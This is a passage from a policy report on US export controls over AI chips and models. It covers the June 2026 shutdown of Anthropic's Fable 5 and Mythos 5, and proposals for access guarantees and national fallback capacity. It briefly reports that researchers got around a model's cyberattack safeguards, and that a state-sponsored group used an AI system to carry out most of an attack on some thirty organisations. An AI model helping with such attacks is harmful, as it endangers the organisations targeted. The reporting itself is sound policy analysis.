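The legal basis for all four is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The basic tool is a licence requirement, under which the exporter has to ask for permission and officials can refuse.

Chips are the simplest case. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and its rules also cover chips that foreign factories, including those in Taiwan, make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that companies with headquarters in China have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever they operate. Refusing to sell chips works slowly, because a country that already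 has them can keep using them for years.

A company that can't buy chips can rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software from abroad is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control.

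In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls a model's weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect customers of a closed model, who never receive them. Rozenshtein explains that it would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff, because the law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

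Shutting down a running service is the fastest method, and it leaves the customer with nothing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do this by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which means the company needs a licence from that moment on. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first, and it has used such letters before to block chip sales to China.

### A published ranking of countries

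In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, could import advanced chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could get almost none. All other countries, including Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, faced a limit on the computing power they could import, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) called an unprecedented step.

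The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about ten times the most that SK Telecom's training run could have used.

Chip companies and allies in the middle tier protested the Diffusion rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but no full replacement came for a year and a half. The rule would have held many countries back, but because its list was published, each government at least knew its status and could argue against it.

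### June 2026

Access was widening just before the cut-off. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among them. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to join.

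President Trump signed an executive order on AI security the same day. It called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which "trusted partners" would get the models first.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive work.

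On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working, which limited the disruption, but some businesses that had built the new ones into their operations had to stop mid-task.

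Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed, saying in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models, including an open Chinese one, could produce the same results.

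There may have been other reasons. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China. Anthropic had also been quarrelling with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists all these explanations and suggests the public may never learn which one was decisive. This is a practical problem for a dependent state, which could screen its companies for Chinese links but can do nothing about a dispute between an American company and the Pentagon.

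On 26 June, Lutnick exempted more than 100 institutions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. All the institutions were American, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, although the ban had also applied to cyber defenders in allied countries.

OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but at the White House's request it limited access to around 20 companies that the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and made the model generally available on 9 July.

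Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. By then, the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 returned more slowly abroad because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners.

### The November rule on rented computing

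On 19 November 2026, the US government closed much of the gap in its control of rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under an arms embargo. The rule also applies to data centres that take on such customers later, and it gave centres that already had them 90 days to obtain a licence. Some very poor countries, such as South Sudan, are in the embargoed group, though few companies there could rent enough computing power to be affected.

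"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, which is less computing power than SK Telecom used for its training run.

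BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that the chips would end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law. The rule restored older licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates. Britain and Kenya need no licence for ordinary purchases, so Kenya now has easier legal access to chips than the Emirates, although it has far less money to buy them.

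Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Malaysia could therefore gain plenty of computing power while Malaysians control little of it. The rule also creates something like Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, because a data-centre operator in São Paulo must now investigate who owns its customers to comply with American law.

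The same document formally abolished the Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and BIS only issued it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before. A foreign government that wanted to lobby against the next rule might not know which department to approach.

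### China's power over its own suppliers

China's government has at least as much control over its AI companies. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers a generative AI service to the public, and developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The state also holds "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights, in leading AI companies. These measures are domestic, but they probably also allow officials to discourage companies from launching services abroad.

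China also has export controls. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. In 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of some rare-earth magnets, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to pause production. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which gives it leverage over other countries, as the United States has with chips.

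Woodward and Rogoyski think China could restrict its companies' future models too, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. A country already running Kimi K3 on its own machines would keep it but not get the next version, so it would fall behind slowly rather than lose service immediately. A country that relies on a Chinese company to host or maintain the model would be more exposed.

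### The case for control

Supplier states have serious reasons to control AI. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and had itself kept the model from the general public. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an earlier Anthropic system to attack about thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If officials believe the safeguards on a much stronger model have failed, months of public consultation would be too slow. Controls also benefit allies, because attackers with such a model would be unlikely to limit themselves to American targets.

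Supplier states also have sound reasons to control chips. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China, and a ban on sales achieves little if a Chinese developer can rent the same chips abroad. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government power to block dangerous models days before the letter arrived, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

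The June order is harder to defend because it covered so many people. It was legally justified by the risk from foreign military intelligence, and the regulation behind it names specific countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreigner. It may also have hurt mainly defenders. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, doubts that it denied China much, since by his count at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to America's, and China had recently announced programmes that find flaws about as well as Mythos.

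The US government doesn't accept this kind of risk for itself. A week before the letter, the White House had ordered its security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable an AI system they depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic disable a system that US allies depended on. Dependent states might be able to get a similar promise by negotiating access guarantees.

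### Aberration or precedent

There are good reasons to think the June 2026 shutdown was a one-off. The circumstances were unusual, and the government was already fighting with the company and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The shutdown also hit American customers and could have shaken investors' confidence in the whole industry, which gives officials a reason not to repeat it.

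The legal basis is weak too. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or remote use of one as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The November rule avoids this dispute because it controls rented computing by restricting chip sales rather than by treating remote use as an export.

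But officials have kept the option of restricting access. In the June exemption letter, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). That threat makes the scheme close to mandatory in practice.

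Sudden worldwide recalls may well stay rare, but staged releases that start with American organisations could easily become normal. The wait for GPT-5.6 was 13 days, which is very short compared with a capability lag of six months or more. The wait would matter much more if it grew to six months, or if attackers obtained a comparable model in the meantime.

The June shutdown was short partly because it hurt Americans, and it hurt them only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If developers learn to verify nationality, the government could cut off only foreigners. That would hurt Americans much less, so the government could keep the ban for longer.

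Dependent states may respond to the risk of losing access before a supplier restricts it. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. After the June order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

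American controls on encryption software in the 1990s largely failed because people could copy the software and share it. Outsiders can't copy Fable 5 because its weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Open models are more like the encryption software, since people can copy them. Within days of the shutdown, developers in China, Brazil and Japan were promoting alternatives to American models.

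## Agreements that guarantee access, and what would enforce them

A dependent state can try to obtain an access guarantee, a binding promise by a supplier state or company not to withdraw AI services except on stated grounds and by a stated procedure. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments seek guarantees modelled on supply agreements for energy and defence, with published criteria for restriction, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. None of the main American AI deals so far offers all four.

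American law already guarantees this kind of access for some agricultural exports, but not for AI services. After the 1980 grain embargo against the Soviet Union angered American farmers, Congress barred presidents from stopping agricultural exports under contracts made before an embargo, provided delivery is due within 270 days.

### What the agreement would say

The agreement would list the only grounds on which a supplier could restrict access, such as evidence that a hostile military was using the model or that the model's safeguards against helping attackers had failed. A trade dispute would not qualify, nor would a dispute between a developer and its own government. The restriction could also be no broader than its reason justified. Officials worried about Chinese military intelligence, for example, could cut off customers with links to it, but not all foreign customers.

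Access agreements need a separate rule for wartime. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) proposes that contracts ban suppliers from unilaterally withdrawing service during an active conflict. Gupta recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Crimea in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate the Starlink satellite network there.

A month's notice would be reasonable for most restrictions, but officials who think attackers are already using a model won't wait that long. An emergency rule could let them act immediately if they explained the restriction to the affected governments within three days. Governments currently get less than this. The November rule on rented computing took effect the day the Bureau of Industry and Security published it, and the 60-day public comment period began afterwards.

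Exemptions would keep the service running for hospitals, power grids, payment systems and the people who defend them from cyberattack. The two sides would have to agree on a list of named organisations in advance, because there would be no time to vet them once a shutdown began. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect allies to lobby for tiered access like this if American restrictions tighten. Each organisation on the list also gives adversaries another route by which they could reach the model, so supplier states will want to keep the list short.

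A restriction would end after, say, 60 days unless the supplier renewed it and gave reasons to a joint panel. Otherwise a temporary ban can last for years because no official has to do anything to continue it.

Financial remedies cost suppliers less than they might appear to. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for a service, and the contract gives it ten times the daily fee for each day lost. A 19-day shutdown would cost the supplier about $5.2 million. If the supplier expected one such shutdown every ten years, the promise would cost it about $520,000 a year, or about 5% of the annual fee. But the company would be paying for its government's decision. The government would have more reason to hesitate before cutting off access if it had to pay the compensation itself, but it would also be less likely to agree to those terms.

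The strongest clause would let the dependent state keep a copy of the model's weights in a domestic data centre and run it if the service stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski advise holding stored weights and the hardware to run them, since a supplier can close a hosted backup as easily as the original service. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3, a very large model, and a country would need many more to serve a whole government. Developers would object because the weights, their most valuable asset, could be stolen from one more place. They might agree to store an older model, in which case the agreement should also specify how often they must replace it.

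A supplier can also degrade a service without stopping it, which Gupta calls a "soft kill switch". It could slow the answers or switch the customer to a less accurate model or an older version. The agreement could require the supplier to disclose such changes, and the customer could check by asking the same 1,000 questions every week. If a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone would rarely move the score by more than about 3.5 points between two runs, so a fall of five points would be a warning. The questions would have to stay secret, or the supplier could give its best service only when answering them.

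### Who would have to sign

The supplier state's signature matters most, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. An American president could sign an executive agreement quickly, but a successor could abandon it, and it wouldn't change export law. Congress would have to amend the Export Control Reform Act to bind the Commerce Department. The Act also shields export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a foreign ministry couldn't count on an American judge to enforce the notice period unless Congress changed that too. The department could instead write an exemption into its own regulations, which would be faster but just as easy to reverse.

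A developer can promise things within its control, such as not retiring a model without a replacement, keeping the list of exempt customers ready, and handing over a stored copy. The November rule abolished the general control on model weights, so the developer can probably send them to most countries without a licence, although the Commerce Department could still require a licence by letter.

Having the cloud provider sign the agreement adds little by itself. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the developer. But a stored copy still needs someone willing to run it, and an American cloud company would have to obey American orders even in a data centre in London or Nairobi. The dependent state would therefore need a domestic operator or a law that let it take temporary control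 of the data centre.

Laws that require companies to defy a foreign government often fail. A European Union regulation forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Iran. But SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions.

The dependent state would have obligations too. It would need a secure data centre, officials who could inspect it, and laws against stealing or re-exporting the weights. Britain has most of the necessary institutions, while Kenya would probably have to build several.

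### June 2026 under such an agreement

A list of permitted grounds for restricting access would not have prevented the order against Anthropic, because any realistic agreement would accept the stated reason, a risk from foreign military intelligence. The rule that a restriction must be no broader than its reason requires would have been more useful, since the order covered every foreigner. But Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, let alone which had links to a foreign military, so even a narrow order might have forced it to switch off Fable 5 for the general public.

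The exemption list would have made the biggest difference. Anthropic already knew who was using Mythos 5, because only selected partners had access. The approved foreign defenders could therefore have kept their access from the first night. The government's exemptions came two weeks later and left these defenders out. The list would also have had to cover Anthropic's foreign employees, or the company might have struggled to run the service. Officials reportedly distrusted one South Korean partner, and the agreement would have let them remove only that organisation.

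Consultation might have shortened the ban. According to David Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness before they acted, so they probably also had time to warn allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute could then have tested Anthropic's claim that weaker models produced the same results. The institute took a week to publish its test of Kimi K3.

A 60-day limit would have changed nothing in June, because the shutdown lasted 19 days. Compensation would have arrived too late to help a business that had stopped mid-task. A stored copy of an older model would not have helped either, because Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. These three clauses protect against a longer or wider withdrawal.

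### What existing deals promise

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, is an obvious place to put an access guarantee. Groups of companies offer complete packages of chips, data tools, models, security and applications, and American diplomats present these packages to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications to join the program by the summer. The government picked the first 33 groups in November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's new name for AI.

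The programme's benefits go to exporters, which can get introductions to foreign officials, faster licence reviews and referrals for government finance. But the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) rules out any guarantee of a licence, financing or diplomatic support, and the benefits do not include a right to continued service for the buyer. The rules also exclude Chinese companies, even as subcontractors or local partners, and open-weight models from Chinese developers. Foreign "national champions" can sometimes provide the models or most of the hardware, but only in packages for their home country. For example, a South Korean developer could supply the model for South Korea but not for Kenya.

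Public money could make the offer more attractive to poor countries. The Atlantic Council describes new financing through the World Bank and two American agencies, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help public services use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) proposes aiming the programme at treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South, where companies may not invest enough without help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

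Their article appeared the day before the order against Anthropic. *美国AI战略的悖论* (凤凰网科技, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios the sudden ban showed that decision-makers no longer valued the strategy behind the programme.

The United Arab Emirates got more specific terms. Its partnership with the United States includes a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus, about five times the size of today's largest data centres. In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, and promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those at home. Chatham House considers that the country negotiated from strength because it had money and energy to offer. Yet its supply of advanced chips still depends on American export licences.

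Qatar's deal came four days after that rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises permission to export up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and American companies will operate the other 200,000 in Qatar. These figures are maximums, so the United States could send far fewer without breaking the deal. Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who its customers are. American officials will monitor this continuously.

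Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, from minerals to models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. India signed in February 2026. The United States announced an expansion of the initiative on 25 June (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026), while its ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models was still in force. In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

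Pax Silica's partners may have to give up more than they expected. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters, warning that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had also joined, but the wording could also cover a group that Europe, Japan and South Korea set up for themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

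Britain's September 2025 Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States is a memorandum without legal force. Leicht thought much of it pointed in the right direction, but it stalled within months because of disagreements over other trade issues.

| Arrangement | Promise to the partner | Binding part | What the partner gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exports Program | Complete AI packages, possible help with finance | Eligibility rules for exporters | Acceptance of packages without Chinese suppliers |
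| Emirates partnership | Advanced chips and a large AI campus | Security conditions on the chips | Investment and limits on ties with China |
| Qatar deal | Licences for up to 300,000 chips | Security and customer checks | Continuous American monitoring |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains | Nothing enforceable | Political alignment, perhaps exclusive |
| British technology deal | Cooperation on research and infrastructure | Nothing enforceable | Progress on wider trade talks |

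All five deal with getting AI into a country. None gives the partner an enforceable right to keep using a model.

### The national-security exception

No supplier state would sign an access guarantee without a national security exception, but a broad exception would make the guarantee worthless. The American law on food exports lets the president break contracts during a declared national emergency, and the United States has been under at least one such emergency since 1979.

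World trade law has a similar weakness, because it allows a country to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances. A World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that judges could review at least part of such a claim. The United States disagrees, and in 2022 it rejected rulings against the steel and aluminium tariffs it had justified on security grounds.

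An agreement could limit the damage by requiring compensation even when the exception applied. Officials could still act in a real emergency, but they would have a reason not to invent one. The agreement could also require them to show their evidence to a few allied officials with security clearance, which would protect secrets better than a public court would.

These limits work only if the supplier intends to keep its word. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the June order. It notes that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and concludes that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage.

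### Why Europe built Galileo

The history of satellite navigation shows how hard it is to reassure even an ally. Until 2000, the United States degraded civilian GPS signals, limiting their accuracy to about 100 metres. In 2007, it announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the feature that did this. A president could reverse a policy overnight but could not add the feature to satellites already in orbit. The US armed forces could still jam the signal over a particular area.

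Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. It committed money to development in 2002 despite objections from the Pentagon, which worried that Galileo's signals would overlap with an American military signal. The two sides settled that dispute in 2004 and agreed to make the systems compatible. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, after Europe had spent roughly €10 billion. Ordinary phones now use both systems, so Europeans still benefit from GPS and have an alternative if it stops working.

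Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. An AI version of Galileo would also age much faster, since a navigation satellite from 2010 still works but an AI model that took 14 years to build would be far out of date. The American decision of 2007 is easier to copy. If a customer stores a model's weights, the supplier similarly can't withdraw them, so the customer has less need to trust the supplier.

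Owning part of a joint system does not guarantee access to it. Britain helped pay for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, but after voting to leave the union, it lost its place in developing the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces.

### Leverage as enforcement

Countries that supply something the United States needs could threaten to withhold it if they lost access to AI. The Netherlands is the strongest candidate because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use.

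The threat is credible only if carrying it out is worth the cost. Let $A$ be the value of regaining access, $q$ the chance that retaliation would achieve it, and $C$ the cost to the country that retaliates. The threat makes sense if

$$qA > C$$

If losing frontier AI for six months would cost a country $5 billion, and retaliation had a 40% chance of preventing that loss, retaliation would be worth $2 billion. If retaliating would cost the country $6 billion in exports, its threat to retaliate would probably be a bluff, unless it also expected retaliation to deter later cut-offs.

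By this test, the most impressive chokepoints are hard to use. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, it would lose sales from its most valuable company, and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would be hurt first. ASML also makes part of its light source in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by withholding that part. Chip factories could keep using their existing machines for a while, so withholding new ones would be a poor response to a 19-day shutdown but a plausible deterrent against a cut-off lasting years.

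Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to threaten to cut off its supply of chips. But that supply still gives the United States a reason not to harm them.

China's position in rare earths is much easier to use as leverage. The exports earn little compared with the damage a stoppage causes, and China doesn't rely on American protection. It has also shown that it will restrict the exports, so other countries take the threat seriously.

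Gulf states have energy, money and a growing number of American-owned data centres. A company can choose which country to build a data centre in, but once it has built one in Qatar, the Qatari government controls the electricity supply. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift in power towards the host country the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). With AI, the shift may be short-lived because owners replace their chips every few years and could put the next ones elsewhere. Concentrating chips in the Gulf also exposes them to attack. Gupta notes that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates in 2026.

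A large market is a more flexible source of leverage. The European Union could exclude American companies from some public contracts, which would harm Europe less than banning their models for everyone. American developers want foreign revenue and would lobby against a cut-off, but in June their government put security first.

How long leverage lasts depends on how quickly the other side finds substitutes. Let $L$ be the supplier state's loss if the dependent state retaliates, $p$ the probability it assigns to retaliation, and $G$ its gain from cutting off access. The threat deters as long as $pL > G$. If substitutes reduce the loss by a share $r$ every year, that remains true for

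$$T = \frac{\ln(pL/G)}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

years. Suppose the expected loss is four times the gain. If substitutes reduce it by 10% a year, the leverage lasts about 13 years. If an open threat frightens the supplier into replacing 30% a year, it lasts less than four. The Stanford memo similarly warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before companies turn to other suppliers.

A supplier's leverage can weaken as its customers find alternatives. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials that it sold to South Korea. South Korea found other suppliers and increased its own production, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Rare earths proved harder to replace. After China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan took roughly a decade to reduce its reliance on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%. ASML's leverage should last longer still, since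 its machines took some twenty years to develop. TSMC's may weaken sooner, because the company has committed $165 billion to production in Arizona.

Brookings opposes using these positions as threats at all, because the United States could respond with conditions on chip licences, tariffs or pressure through its military alliances. It prefers to make mutual dependence more visible so that both sides hold back. Open threats do seem wasteful because they can quickly lose their force, but the United States has little reason to hold back unless it believes retaliation is possible. Countries could prepare the legal powers and stockpiles they would need without announcing when they would use them, and they would have more bargaining power together.

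Kenya has almost no leverage of this kind. Its geothermal power can attract data centres, but investors can find electricity in many other countries. Kenya would gain most from rules that apply to every customer, as it did when the United States improved the GPS signal for the whole world. A guarantee that Europe negotiated only for itself would not improve Kenya's position.

### Importing AI on negotiated terms

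Leicht, who co-wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal, argues that middle powers should import frontier AI and focus on negotiating good terms. In this view, older models won't always be enough, because slightly better AI could determine which companies win a market or whether defenders can stop a cyberattack. Few countries could afford to build the best models themselves. A national project can also fail so slowly that ministers keep waiting for it while other countries secure their supply.

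Most countries currently import AI through subscriptions, pay-as-you-go services and foreign open-weight models. Leicht considers all three unreliable because suppliers can change prices, conditions or release plans. The alternative is a government-backed framework agreement with each major developer, which would cover the government's own use and set minimum terms for private customers.

Leicht separates three dangers that need different terms. To protect itself from rising prices, a country needs software that lets it switch between models. It also needs computing power from several countries and companies in case supply is reduced, because it can't stockpile AI capability the way it can oil. To prepare for a complete cut-off, it needs secure domestic computing for national security and a weaker but friendly developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared backup.

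The main objection is that a closer relationship makes leaving harder. Even the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, which supports the American programme, argues that a health ministry's choice of supplier is nearly impossible to reverse after installation, though it treats this as an advantage for the United States. Chatham House warns that aligned countries may lose access to rival technology and have few options if their partner's priorities change. It advises them to put the access guarantees and the conditions for suspension in writing, and to keep the technical staff they would need to end the partnership.

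Leicht also expected a complete cut-off to ruin the supplier country's credibility for a long time. The reaction to the June ban suggests a smaller penalty, though the ban was short. The European Union joined Pax Silica that same month, and Qatar signed its chip deal in November. Governments may have been angry but had no better alternative, so the risk to a supplier's reputation is weak protection on its own.

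Importing frontier AI is still the better choice for most countries, because going without it would harm them every day, while a cut-off may never come. But an exclusive deal can be worse than no deal. A country that agrees to remove Chinese models and avoid independent partnerships gives up the alternatives it would need in a cut-off, and so far it would get no enforceable promise in return. The Emirates could demand a guarantee in exchange, since the United States wants their money and energy. Kenya has less to bargain with, so it should be especially careful about giving up its right to use other suppliers.

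## National strategies: what one country can build for itself

A government without an enforceable guarantee of AI access needs fallback capacity, meaning models and compute under its own control, to keep essential services running through a cut-off. The price depends mostly on whether it wants to train models or only run them.

### The cost of training and the cost of inference

Training sovereignty means being able to build competitive models at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. The developer also needs a cluster of about 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Faster chips make the cluster outdated within a few years, so the country would have to keep paying.

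Inference sovereignty means being able to run good models within the country, whoever trained them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost is this low because someone else has paid for the training and the state has to run the models only for its own essential services.

A state can also train a model well below the frontier. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, SK Telecom's training run would have cost $5 million to $8 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. About 40% of government-backed model projects now train their models from scratch, according to CNAS, and about two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

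Renting foreign chips is less risky for training than for inference. When training ends, the country can copy the weights to its own machines, and the cloud provider can't take them back. But a hospital that runs its model on rented foreign chips can lose the service at any time.

### A portfolio for countries that can't reach the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend four purchases for states that start with little. They describe the costs as orders of magnitude.

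| Purchase | Cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
| Legal control of data | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners can see sensitive records |
| Adapted national models | Under $10 million each | Suppliers neglect local languages and needs |
| Testing and skilled people | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state can't judge or make use of AI |

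To run AI models domestically, a country needs stored weights, chips and people who can operate both. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to practise switching critical services from the foreign model to the domestic one, because an untested backup may not work. An older model can sort security logs and review code, but the backup will be weaker at some jobs. In a July 2026 test, the open model Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

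Legal control of data gives officials the right to audit AI systems and decide who may use public records. This control is limited when a foreign company holds the records. For example, a 2018 law allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even if the servers are abroad. The records are better protected if a domestic organisation runs the servers or holds the encryption keys.

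Engineers can adapt an open-weight model by continuing its training on local material, such as court rulings or medical notes in a national language. This costs little because the model already has general abilities. But the country still relies on a foreign developer for the next version. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that name their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama.

Testing AI models needs little computing power. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre let AI models attack a simulated company network, a full attempt cost about £65. Most of the budget therefore goes on people who can design such tests and interpret the results, and they can leave. Chatham House notes that authorities in Shenzhen offer AI professionals free or cheaper housing, which many governments would struggle to match.

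### Where governments have put their money

Governments have mostly bought hardware. In the CNAS index, 59% of the 184 projects involve infrastructure, 32% models and only 9% data. Infrastructure's share rose to 80% among projects launched in the first half of 2026.

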